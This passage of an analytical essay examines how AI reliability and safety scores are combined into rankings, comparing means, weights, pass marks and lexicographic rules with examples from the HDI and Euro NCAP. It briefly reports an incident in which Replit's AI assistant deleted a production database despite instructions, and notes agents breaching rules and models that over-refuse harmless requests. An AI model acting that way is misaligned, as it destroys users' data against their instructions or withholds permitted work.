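| LLaMA-3-7B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Apart from Falcon's zero, the published calibration scores don't follow from the published errors. They are closer to min-max scores, which would be 1.00 for Mistral-8x22B and 0.87 for Scout, but they don't match those either. Salla and colleagues say the composite uses predictions after a further calibration step. That can't explain the difference, because the lowest error they report after this step is 0.025, which would give a score of at most 0.60.

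The three lowest composite scores don't equal the means of their parts. The error matters most for Mistral-7B, because its published score of 0.63 puts it in the middle of three reliability tiers, while the mean of its parts, 0.58, would put it in the lowest. Salla and colleagues treat a score of at least 0.8 as high reliability with little need for supervision, a score from 0.6 to 0.8 as requiring human oversight, and a lower score as unsuitable where safety is critical.

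The uncertainty scores are also inconsistent. Gemma 2 and Scout have the same AUROC, 0.852, so both should score 0.70 instead of 0.71 and 0.64. With that correction, Scout leads whether or not Falcon is in the table, so the reversal above illustrates how the formula works and isn't a finding about these two models.

Recalculating everything only swaps two neighbouring pairs in the order of the ten models, DeepSeek R1 with Qwen3-235B and MiniMax-Text-01 with Scout. The tiers change much more. No model reaches the top tier, and Gemma 2, Kimi K2 and Mistral-7B fall from the middle tier to the lowest.

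Even correctly calculated tiers would depend on which models were included. If an eleventh model with a calibration error of 0.31 were added to the table, Mistral-8x22B's calibration score would rise from 0.50 to 0.90 and its composite from 0.68 to 0.81. Mistral-8x22B would then qualify for use with minimal supervision, although the model itself had not changed.

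## Averaging and choosing weights

Averaging is compensatory, so a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. The kind of average and the weights determine how much one score must rise to offset a given drop in another, but publishers of rankings often don't calculate this.

### Exchange rates under different means

A weighted arithmetic mean multiplies each score x by a weight w and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Both belong to the family of power means:

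M = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + … + wₙxₙ^p)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. M approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest single score as p falls towards minus infinity.

To find the exchange rate between two properties, let the score on property 1 fall slightly and ask how much property 2 must rise to keep M the same. M is constant when the sum in brackets is constant, and a small change in x changes its term by w × p × x^(p − 1) times as much. The two changes cancel when

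rise in x₂ per unit lost in x₁ = (w₁ / w₂) × (x₂ / x₁)^(1 − p)

Under an arithmetic mean, the last factor is always 1, so the rate is the same for every system. Under a geometric mean, it is x₂/x₁, so offsetting a loss on a weak property requires a larger gain elsewhere. The table compares a lopsided profile with an even one, using equal weights.

| Mean | p | (0.9, 0.9, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | Rise in one 0.9 score that offsets a fall of 0.01 in the 0.3 score |
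|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.003 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The choice of mean also affects which scores developers have reason to improve. Under an arithmetic mean, raising the weak score from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.033, as much as raising one of the strong scores from 0.9 to 1. Under a geometric mean, the first improvement adds 0.063 and the second only 0.022. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly argues that countries have more to gain from improving their weak scores when the index is geometric.

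On published reliability scores, though, replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean changes little. When scores are close together, the geometric mean is lower by roughly their variance divided by twice their average. For the Princeton tracker's top agent, that difference is 0.002. Using a geometric mean of the three groups reverses the order of only three of the tracker's 105 pairs of agents, all between seventh and eleventh place, and some of those pairs are close enough that rounding could affect their order.

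### The Human Development Index

The best-known dispute over this choice concerns the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes to compare countries by life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean of the three scores with a geometric mean. Francisco Rodríguez, its head of research, justified the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* by arguing that the less a country has of something, the more an improvement should count. After an HIV epidemic, for example, a country should put more emphasis on health than before, and an arithmetic mean can't reflect that.

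In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the new index. The amount was $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The switch to a geometric mean lowered the index's implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

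Zimbabwe's figure is so low because its income was barely above the minimum on the index's scale. Its income score was close to zero, and under a geometric mean any gain on a score near zero is worth a great deal. With the scales in the UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), which start at 20 years of life and $100 of income, the value of one more year is approximately

income × ln(income / 100) / (life expectancy − 20)

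For Benin, with an income of $3,806 and a life expectancy of 60.8 years, that is about $340. An arithmetic mean on the same scales would give about $390.

Rodríguez answered that the index measures capabilities (people's real opportunities to lead lives they value), not welfare. Extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in rich countries, so longevity looks enormously valuable there by comparison. He also pointed out that the new formula hardly changed the overall picture. Sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, objected that UNDP could not both call trade-offs irrelevant and fault the old index for having constant ones.

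Ravallion seems right about that, and Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls his criticism compelling. But sensible trade-offs don't guarantee a sensible ranking. According to *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, Ravallion's alternative to the Human Development Index has better trade-offs but produces worse rankings. Someone choosing a formula should therefore check both the trade-offs and the rankings.

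When a reliability ranking uses a geometric mean, a very low score can easily create an unreasonable trade-off. Salla and colleagues rescale AUROC, which turns Gemini 3.5 Flash's 0.54 into 0.08. In an equally weighted geometric mean of that rescaled score, consistency and robustness, a rise in AUROC from 0.54 to 0.55 would make up for a fall in consistency from 0.77 to 0.62. Hardly any buyer would accept that trade-off. Before adopting a geometric mean, a tester should work out how large a fall in the other measures would be offset by a small gain in the weakest score in the table.

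UNDP takes a geometric mean across dimensions, but within education it takes an arithmetic mean of the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect, because it is willing to let one fully substitute for the other. A reliability ranking could likewise use an arithmetic mean within a group of similar metrics and a geometric mean across the groups.

### What a weight means

People usually set weights by asking how important each property is. In an average, however, the weights only determine how much of one property makes up for a loss in another. If consistency has a weight of 0.2 and robustness 0.1, a gain of 0.01 in consistency raises the arithmetic mean as much as a gain of 0.02 in robustness, and someone can think consistency very important and still find that tradeoff wrong. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) criticizes practitioners for collecting weights as measures of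 importance even though they know weights aren't.

A better way to choose weights is to ask someone which of two profiles they would rather have. The tracker's top agent scores 0.82 for consistency and 0.84 for predictability, and the second-ranked agent scores 0.84 and 0.80. Leaving robustness aside, a manager who finds these equally attractive would give up 0.04 of predictability to gain 0.02 of consistency, and so should give consistency twice the weight of predictability.

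Statisticians sometimes define a property's importance as the share of the variation in the final score that it accounts for. A simple version of this calculation divides the variance of the tracker's overall score according to each group's covariance with it. Predictability then accounts for about 71%, consistency for 16% and robustness for 14%, although all three have the same weight. *Ratings and rankings* found that in most of the cases it examined, no set of weights would give the properties their intended importance in this sense. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) proposes a method for keeping the intended shares whatever the data look like.

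That seems the wrong aim for a ranking, because each measure's share of the variation depends on which systems are in the table, while an exchange rate between measures does not. If every agent on a shortlist had the same safety score, safety would account for none of the variation, however much it mattered to the buyer.

### Weights hidden in groups

Averaging in stages gives the individual metrics weights that the formula never states. In the tracker, Rabanser and colleagues build each of the three equally weighted groups from a different number of metrics:

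| Metric | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|
| Brier score | 1/3 |
| Outcome consistency, resource consistency | 1/9 each |
| Tool failures, altered data formats, paraphrase | 1/9 each |
| Kinds of action, order of actions | 1/18 each |
| Calibration, AUROC, both safety metrics | 0 |

A gain of 0.01 on the Brier score thus counts as much as a gain of 0.03 in outcome consistency, or 0.06 in consistency in the order of actions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users with open-ended creative work might leave out the two metrics about actions, because variety can be welcome in such work. This would raise the weights of outcome and resource consistency from 1/9 to 1/6 each.

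The OECD handbook points out that equal weighting still assigns weights, and that it matters whether individual metrics or groups of metrics are weighted equally. Either version could accurately be called "equally weighted". Giving the eight included metrics 1/8 each, instead of giving the three groups 1/3 each, puts the tracker's second-ranked agent first, by 0.876 to 0.869, and moves the fifth-ranked agent up to third.

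When two measures overlap, they count the same quality twice. The usual remedy is to drop one or reduce both weights, but the handbook warns against doing this based on a correlation alone. Its example is the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 but may describe different things.

### Where weights come from

Equal weights are the usual default. They are easy to explain, but they can also conceal that nobody had a reason for them.

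Testers can get weights from experts in several ways. In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the measures, and the tester averages the results. The handbook considers this workable for up to 10 or 12 measures, after which the task becomes a strain, and warns that experts may give points to whatever seems most urgent at the time. In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare two measures at a time on a scale from 1 to 9. Twelve measures require 66 comparisons, but the repetition lets the tester check whether an expert's answers are consistent. In both procedures, experts judge how important the measures are, and the tester then uses their answers as exchange rates between measures.

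Conjoint analysis avoids that mismatch. Respondents choose between complete profiles, as the manager did above, and the tester infers the weights from their choices. It needs many respondents and many choices, so it is better suited to a funded public ranking than to a single purchase.

Weights can be calculated from the data instead of set by judgment, but they often don't reflect how much each measure matters. Principal component analysis gives the most weight to measures that are correlated with each other, so a property unrelated to the others gets little weight, even though no other measure supplies the same information. Another method, the unobserved components model, gives less weight to noisier measures. This makes sense when all the measures are meant to capture one thing, but less so when resistance to attack matters most and is hard to measure.

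The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each system the weights most favorable to it. It is politically appealing because nobody can complain that the weights are unfair. On the tracker's printed scores for the three groups, the five agents that no other agent dominates would all tie for first, so buyers would learn nothing beyond what they already knew from checking dominance.

The OECD handbook compares five methods of setting weights on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland comes first under all five. Korea is fifth with equal weights but second under the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts gave technology exports and university education together almost half of the weight. Norway ranks anywhere from fifth to sixteenth.

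Use-specific weights are based on one application. A company that sends doubtful cases to staff can estimate how much review time a point of predictability saves, and a company with unreliable internal systems can make a similar estimate for robustness. These weights are the easiest to defend, provided the company sets them before seeing which agent they favour. The handbook treats all weights as value judgements, whatever method produced them, and its main recommendation is that the process be transparent.

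Weights matter most when the measures are unrelated. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) describes a weighted average of accuracy, calibration and three other metrics for more than 500 image classifiers. The five metrics were largely independent, so a model's good result on one was little help in predicting its results on the others. Some techniques, such as fine-tuning large pre-trained models, improved all five, which raises the weighted average under any positive weights.

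### Trying other weights on the tracker

Changing the weights is enough to reverse the order of the tracker's top three agents. In the last column, robustness gets 70% of the weight and the other two groups get 15% each, as a company whose tools often fail might choose.

| Published rank | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights | Weights 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
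| 1 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.867 (1st) | 0.907 (3rd) |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.863 (2nd) | 0.911 (2nd) |
| 3 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.850 (3rd) | 0.916 (1st) |

Less extreme weights can also change the winner. If predictability's weight falls from its current 33% to below about 27%, and consistency and robustness split the rest equally, the second-ranked agent overtakes the first.

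One way to test an order is to leave out one group of measures at a time and see whether the order changes. Mushkani does this in *Measuring What Matters* for an index of how AI companies involve the public in their decisions. In the tracker, the second-ranked agent moves to first when predictability is left out. When consistency is left out, the agents ranked first, third and sixth tie on the printed scores.

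A more thorough test is to try every possible weighting. With three groups, the possible weightings form a triangle, and each leading agent comes first in one region of it. The top agent leads in about 47% of the triangle, the second in 37%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 11% and the seventh-ranked agent in 4%. GPT-5.5 ties for first along one edge, and no other agent comes first anywhere. A buyer without settled weights can therefore drop the other ten agents and study these five.

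The handbook recommends varying the choice of measures, the rescaling and the aggregation rule as well as the weights. It separates uncertainty analysis, which measures how far the ranks move, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies which choice moves them. The result should be a range of ranks for each entry instead of a single position.

### aiXamine

The largest test of this kind on AI systems is by Deniz and colleagues, whose platform aiXamine ran 46 tests on 121 models. The tests fall into nine "services":

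- hallucination, code security, safety alignment and over-refusal;
- adversarial robustness, jailbreak robustness and robustness to unfamiliar styles of text;
- privacy and fairness.

The overall score is the mean of the nine service means, so nested averaging again gives the tests implicit weights. The single test of robustness to unfamiliar styles counts seven times as much as each of the seven hallucination tests.

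Deniz and colleagues defined six user profiles, one with equal weights and five with more weight on the services that matter in a given setting. The healthcare profile, for instance, emphasises hallucination, privacy and safety. They chose the weights themselves, drawing on regulatory guidance, and call them one reasonable choice. They then reranked the 15 models with the highest equal-weight scores. Some of their model labels are misleading, so the table uses the full names. "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

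| Model | Equal | Healthcare | Code assistant | Customer chatbot | Content moderator | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 | 15 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 15 |

Four models come first under at least one weight profile, and GPT-5 mini never falls below third. On average, switching from one profile to another reverses the order of 27% of model pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.455. GPT-4o moves the most, 13 places, because it has the best privacy score of any model, 91.1, and one of the weaker jailbreak scores, 51.4. Qwen3.5-27B shows the opposite pattern, scoring 99.5 for jailbreak robustness and 48.4 for privacy.

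Deniz and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and compared each resulting order with the equal-weight one. Across all the models, tau averaged 0.775, which means about 11% of pairs of models changed order. They conclude that the broad tiers are stable but the order within the top tier is not. The top four models together took first place in 82% of the draws, but eight models came first at least once, and on average two thirds of the usual top five stayed there.

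The two values of tau are not directly comparable, because the full list runs from very weak models to strong ones, while the top 15 are within seven points of one another. Random weights are also a harsh test, because a typical draw gives one service about 31% of the weight and another only about 1%. The 27% figure is more relevant to somebody choosing among leading models.

Weights matter here because a model that scores well on one service may score poorly on another. Over-refusal scores, on which higher means fewer refusals of harmless requests, have a correlation of −0.39 with jailbreak robustness, so models that resist attacks better tend to refuse more harmless requests. Privacy is nearly unrelated to most other services, with an average absolute correlation of 0.13, although it has a moderate correlation of 0.38 with safety alignment. Adversarial robustness and robustness to unfamiliar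 styles have a correlation of 0.75 and together make up 22% of the overall score, so equal weighting may count some of the same quality twice.

The choice of mean again affects the ranking much less than the weights do. Using a geometric mean across the nine services leaves the first eight models in the same order.

An overall gain can also conceal a large loss. GPT-5 mini scores 3.8 points higher overall than GPT-4o but 21.7 points lower on privacy. Under equal weights, its 38.8-point gain on jailbreak more than offsets that loss. Deniz and colleagues present this as a change from one generation to the next, which is a little unfair to the newer generation because GPT-5 mini is a small model and GPT-4o was not. A buyer choosing between the two would find it more useful to know the privacy weight at which their order changes. Privacy counts for 11% of the score under equal weights. If it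 counts for more than about 24% and the other eight services share the remaining weight equally, GPT-4o ranks higher.

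## Minimum standards, worst-score rules and lexicographic order

Every average lets a gain on one property make up for a loss on another at some exchange rate, but for some losses no rate is acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. The database's owner would probably not have accepted better paraphrase stability as compensation.

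Strength on one property is a poor reason to accept weakness on another when the harm can't be undone or falls on people who get none of the benefit. The same is true when the system needs every property at once, since an attacker can exploit one weak point however strong the rest of the system is. Letting strengths compensate for weaknesses makes more sense when a person checks the output. A programmer can tolerate an inconsistent coding assistant that is often right, because they can reject its bad suggestions. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

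Non-compensatory rules limit how far a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another, or forbid it entirely. They solve a real problem, but most of them require scores more precise or more comparable than current tests provide.

### Why the Princeton team keeps safety out of the mean

Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall score because severe failures are rare, and an average hides rare events. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. If safety were a fourth group with a quarter of the weight, the catastrophes would lower this agent's overall score by 0.0025, and a rise of 0.01 in robustness would offset that. Adding safety this way would barely change the published order. On the printed scores, the eleventh agent would move up to ninth and two neighbouring pairs would tie.

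Keeping safety separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because the safety score is itself an average:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of those breaches)

The agent that does catastrophic harm on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor breach, coded as 0.25, on 4% of tasks. The tracker's top agent also scores 0.99, with mostly minor breaches on about 2% of tasks. A separate count of high-severity breaches, with its own limit, would distinguish these agents.

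Rabanser and colleagues say they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint, but they set no limit and exclude no agent from their leaderboard on safety grounds. The last-ranked agent broke a rule on about a third of its tasks and still has an overall score of 0.69. They plan to look for a principled way to include safety in the overall score.

### Pass marks

A pass mark is a minimum score on one property. A system that misses it fails, however good its other scores are. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, without proposing numbers, that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real use.

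Engineers have long used such limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, applies them to individual safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers estimate the risk that the function has to control, and this determines which of four safety integrity levels it must meet, regardless of how well competing products perform. A valve that is cheap or closes quickly is not allowed to fail more often. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit for the strictest level, SIL 4, as a 10⁻⁵ probability of dangerous failure. In the standard's table for functions that act only on demand, 10⁻⁵ is the lower end of the SIL 4 range and the limit is 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands.

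Limits this strict are far beyond what an AI benchmark can check. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The Princeton team ran 26 airline tasks five times each, for a total of 130 trials. Even if none had failed, they would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%, and that bound is too low because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent.

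Euro NCAP, a European organisation that publishes safety ratings for new cars, uses pass marks to award stars. Under its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car gets a score out of 100 in each of four stages: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety. Five stars require at least 80% in every stage, and the limit falls by ten points for each lower star, to 40% for one star. Euro NCAP calls this the "worst score principle". It also calculates a weighted average, with half the weight on Crash Protection, but uses it only to pick the best cars in each class at the end of the year. A car with full marks in three stages and 30% in Safe Driving would average 86% on those weights but get no stars under the full limits.

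Euro NCAP is introducing the limits gradually. In 2026 a five-star car needs only 60% in Safe Driving and 70% in Crash Avoidance. The BMW iX3 earned five stars this year but would have missed them under the 2028 rules, according to Autotouring (2026).

A second kind of limit keeps averaging within a stage from hiding a very low score. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, a car can't get a fifth star if a critical body region, such as the head or chest, scores zero, even when the stage total is high enough. The Princeton safety score has no such limit.

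Applied to the tracker's four group scores, the full star limits would give these results:

| Stars | Agents, by published rank |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 3 to 8, 11 |
| 3 | 9, 12, 13 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 14, 15 |

The second-ranked agent gets its fifth star with a printed predictability score of exactly 0.80. Euro NCAP rounds stage scores down, so a car with 79.879 gets 79. Under the same rule, if the agent's unrounded score is 0.797, it would drop to four stars, alongside the eleventh-ranked agent. With any pass mark, a tiny difference at the limit can change the result even though much larger differences elsewhere do not.

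Euro NCAP has tried to soften the sharp drop in rating just below a threshold. Among the first three stages, up to five surplus points from one stage can now make up a shortfall in a neighbouring one. Euro NCAP introduced this rule mainly to make the rating more stable mathematically, and partly because technology in neighbouring stages can address similar crashes. If an agent's surplus robustness could make up for consistency and predictability in the same way, six of the 15 agents would gain a star, and those ranked third, fourth and fifth would join the top two. But an agent with plenty of robustness and only one weak group would then face the same sharp drop if that group scored just below 0.75.

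Published limits also give manufacturers a target. A Euro NCAP representative told Auto Express that the "formula to get five stars" is common knowledge. The organisation has therefore reserved the right to vary its test scenarios from 2026. Similarly, an AI developer that knows the pass mark for consistency has an incentive to tune its agent to the test, and little reason to exceed the mark by much.

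A tester can also combine an average with a cap. Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, describe an imaginary clinic in which one language model writes a risk assessment before surgery and another compares it with assessments by specialist models. The comparison has five weighted parts, and "critical items" counts for 30%. If the first model misses a major risk, the score for critical items can't exceed 0.40. With perfect marks on the other four parts, the weighted score could still reach 82 out of 100, which counts as medium agreement. A second rule therefore caps the overall score at 69, which counts as low, and sends the case to a person.

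The cap works only if the test detects the omission. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs vulnerable to high oxygen levels for years afterwards. If both models overlook the drug in the patient's record, they agree, so the score stays high and nobody gets a warning.

### Ranking by the worst score

Pass marks don't rank the systems that pass, but the maximin rule does, by comparing their lowest scores. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. The table shows how both rules rank nine of the tracker's agents.

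| Published rank | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety | Worst score | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.82 (1st) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 (2nd) | 2 |
| 3 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.77 (joint 4th) | 4 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.78 (3rd) | 3 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.77 (joint 4th) | 5 |
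| 6 (GPT-5.5) | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.72 (7th) | 7 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 (joint 8th) | 9 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.73 (6th) | 6 |
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.70 (joint 8th) | 8 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash drops from third to a tie for fourth because of its consistency score. Leximin then puts it ahead of the fifth-ranked agent because its predictability score is higher, 0.81 to 0.79. Leximin also puts the eleventh agent above the seventh. Their lowest scores are equal and the eleventh leads by 0.03 on the second-lowest, so the seventh agent's 0.14 lead on robustness does not affect their order.

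A more serious fault is that the worst-score rule can hide a serious weakness, which it is meant to prevent. All 15 agents have their lowest score in consistency or predictability, so their higher robustness and safety scores don't affect the ranking. Suppose the second-ranked agent began committing a high-severity breach on every fifth task. Its safety score would fall from 0.97 to 0.80, but its lowest score is already 0.80, so it would stay in second place.

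Maximin compares scores on different properties directly, so it needs a common scale even more than an average does. The choice of measures matters just as much. Ranking agents by the worst of their twelve metrics, instead of the worst of their four group scores, moves the second agent down to joint seventh and the twelfth agent up to third. The second agent's lowest metric is harm severity, at 0.47, which is measured only on the tasks where it broke a rule, about 6% of the total. The twelfth agent breaks rules more often, on about 10% of tasks, but less seriously.

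Noise also pulls the lowest score down, most of all in systems whose scores are close together. If a system's true score is 0.80 on all four properties and each is measured with a standard error of 0.02, at least one estimate will usually fall below 0.80, and the expected minimum is about 0.78. A system with true scores of 0.79, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, measured with the same error, has an expected minimum of 0.79, so it will tend to rank higher even though its true worst score is lower.

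Maximin fits best when all the scores are in the same unit and somebody can choose the case with the worst score. Success rates for several kinds of jailbreak meet both conditions, because they are all rates and the attacker chooses the method.

### Putting one property first

A lexicographic rule avoids comparing scores across properties. It ranks systems on the most important property and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The table shows the tracker's top seven agents by safety, with ties broken by the published overall order.

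| Safety-first rank | Published rank | Safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 6 (GPT-5.5) | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

The second-ranked agent falls to seventh, and the eleventh rises to sixth. The agent that rises scores 0.01 higher than the other on safety but 0.10 lower overall.

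A safety gap of 0.01 is weak evidence. If the score averages all five runs, one extra high-severity breach in the 130 airline attempts lowers the average across the two benchmarks by about 0.004, so two or three such breaches would account for the gap. A language model also decided what counted as a breach and how severe it was.

The rule also ignores most of the data. Safety alone determines the order of 97 of the 105 pairs of agents, so consistency, predictability and robustness matter only for the eight pairs that tie. If the safety scores had a third decimal place, there would probably be hardly any ties, and the other three groups of measures would have almost no effect on the order.

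Yet anyone who wants to ignore the size of gaps is pushed towards a lexicographic rule. Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, defines a preference between two options as noncompensatory if it depends only on which properties favour each option, and not on how much. (Maximin and pass marks use the levels of the scores, so they don't meet this strict definition.) In principle such a rule need not be lexicographic. It might, for example, let two lesser properties together outweigh a greater one. The difficulty is getting a consistent ranking out of it, as three systems and two properties are enough to show:

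| | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| X | medium | high |
| Y | high | low |
| Z | low | medium |

X and Y each beat the other on one property, and so do Y and Z. If the tester calls every such split a tie, X ties with Y and Y ties with Z, so in a consistent ranking X should tie with Z. But X is better than Z on both properties. The tester therefore has to let the same property decide every split.

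Fishburn proves the general result that a noncompensatory rule must be lexicographic if each property has at least three levels and the rule ranks every possible combination of levels consistently, with ties allowed. He had already surveyed such rules in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules* (1974). He thought noncompensatory preferences were probably much less common than compensatory ones.

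The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that if two properties can each take any value on a continuous scale, no formula can give each system a single score that preserves lexicographic order. If a formula could do this with safety ranked ahead of consistency, the systems at each level of safety would occupy a range of scores, from the least consistent to the most. These ranges could not overlap, because a safer system always scores higher, so each would contain a fraction that belonged to no other range. This is impossible because fractions are countable, meaning they can be listed one after another, while the levels of safety are uncountable.

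This causes no trouble for a table with two decimal places. The formula

100 × safety + overall score

gives 98.76 for the eleventh agent and 97.86 for the second, and it reproduces the safety-first order as long as no overall score reaches 1. On rounded data, then, a lexicographic order is the same as a weighted sum with about 99% of the weight on one property. A buyer who would reject those weights in an average should also reject the safety-first table.

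### Near-ties that go in a circle

Treating small gaps as ties does not always repair the rule. If a buyer ignores differences in safety of up to 0.02 and prefers the more consistent agent when safety is that close, the rule fails on the tracker's top three.

| Comparison | Safety | Consistency | Preferred agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd and 2nd | 1.00 and 0.97, not a tie | not used | 3rd |
| 2nd and 1st | 0.97 and 0.99, a tie | 0.84 and 0.82 | 2nd |
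| 1st and 3rd | 0.99 and 1.00, a tie | 0.82 and 0.77 | 1st |

The third agent beats the second, the second beats the first, and the first beats the third, so no ranking fits all three results. A buyer who compares two agents at a time and keeps the winner will end up with whichever agent they consider last.

The psychologist Amos Tversky described this rule in 1969 and called it a lexicographic semiorder. He also found people whose choices between gambles went in such circles. The circles arise because two scores can each be nearly tied with a third but not with each other, as 0.97 and 1.00 are with 0.99. A smaller tolerance makes circles rarer but doesn't rule them out.

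Bands with fixed limits do rule them out. If every safety score of 0.95 or more belongs to the top band, the three leading agents tie on safety, and consistency puts them in the order second, first, third. Each agent's band depends only on its own score, whereas a tolerance depends on which two agents the buyer is comparing.

However, an agent's rank can still change suddenly at the limits of the bands. If a band starts at 0.98, the second agent drops below both of the others. The tester should therefore choose the limits before seeing the scores, based on the harm that breaches would do, and make the bands wide compared with the noise. If the bands are 0.95 and above, 0.90 to 0.95, and below 0.90, and agents within each band keep their published overall order, the first nine agents stay where they are and none of the others moves more than two places. The tenth, with a safety score of 0.90,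 falls to twelfth, and the thirteenth, with 0.95, rises to eleventh.

### Outranking with a veto

The French operations researcher Bernard Roy took a different approach in the 1960s with a family of methods called ELECTRE. One system outranks another if it passes two tests. The first, concordance, requires that the properties on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight. A slightly worse result on a property can count as equal. The second test is a veto, which the system fails if the other is much better on even one property.

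Suppose a buyer gives the tracker's four groups equal weight and ignores losses of up to 0.01. To outrank another agent, an agent must be at least as good on three of the four groups, and any loss greater than 0.05 triggers a veto. The top agent outranks the second because it leads on predictability and safety and is only 0.01 behind on robustness. It also outranks Gemini 3.5 Flash, with leads on consistency and predictability and a loss of 0.01 on safety. Gemini is at least as good as the second agent on everything except consistency, but its 0.07 loss there triggers the veto. The second agent doesn't outrank Gemini either, because it is at least roughly as good on only two groups. The method therefore puts the top agent above the other two but doesn't rank those two against each other.

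That seems a fair description of the data, but it is also the method's main drawback for anyone who has to publish a list. The buyer must set several thresholds as well as the weights, and a small change in a veto limit can change the result. With a limit of 0.08 instead of 0.05, Gemini would outrank the second agent. Outranking results can also form cycles, as majority votes can.

An advantage is that the weights can mean what people usually intend. In the first test, a weight is a property's share of the vote, which is closer to importance than an exchange rate. In *Non-Compensatory/Non-Linear Composite Indicators for Ranking Countries* (2009), Munda and Nardo recommend non-compensatory methods for ranking countries. They regard the usual way of combining indicators as a technical weakness of such indexes and develop an alternative from multi-criteria decision analysis and social choice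 theory, stating all its assumptions.

Some systems do well whichever rule the tester picks. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) compared 15 ways of ranking embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. Each way paired one of three sets of weights with one of five rules, including a weighted sum and two versions of PROMETHEE II, an outranking method that subtracts each model's losses from its wins to get a complete order. For grouping French texts by topic, two models with eight billion parameters stayed near the top under all the rules, while models in the middle of the table moved more. The tracker's rankings partly follow the same pattern. Its top agent is first or second by mean, worst score, leximin and safety-first order, but its second-ranked agent falls as low as seventh.

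### Pass marks followed by a mean

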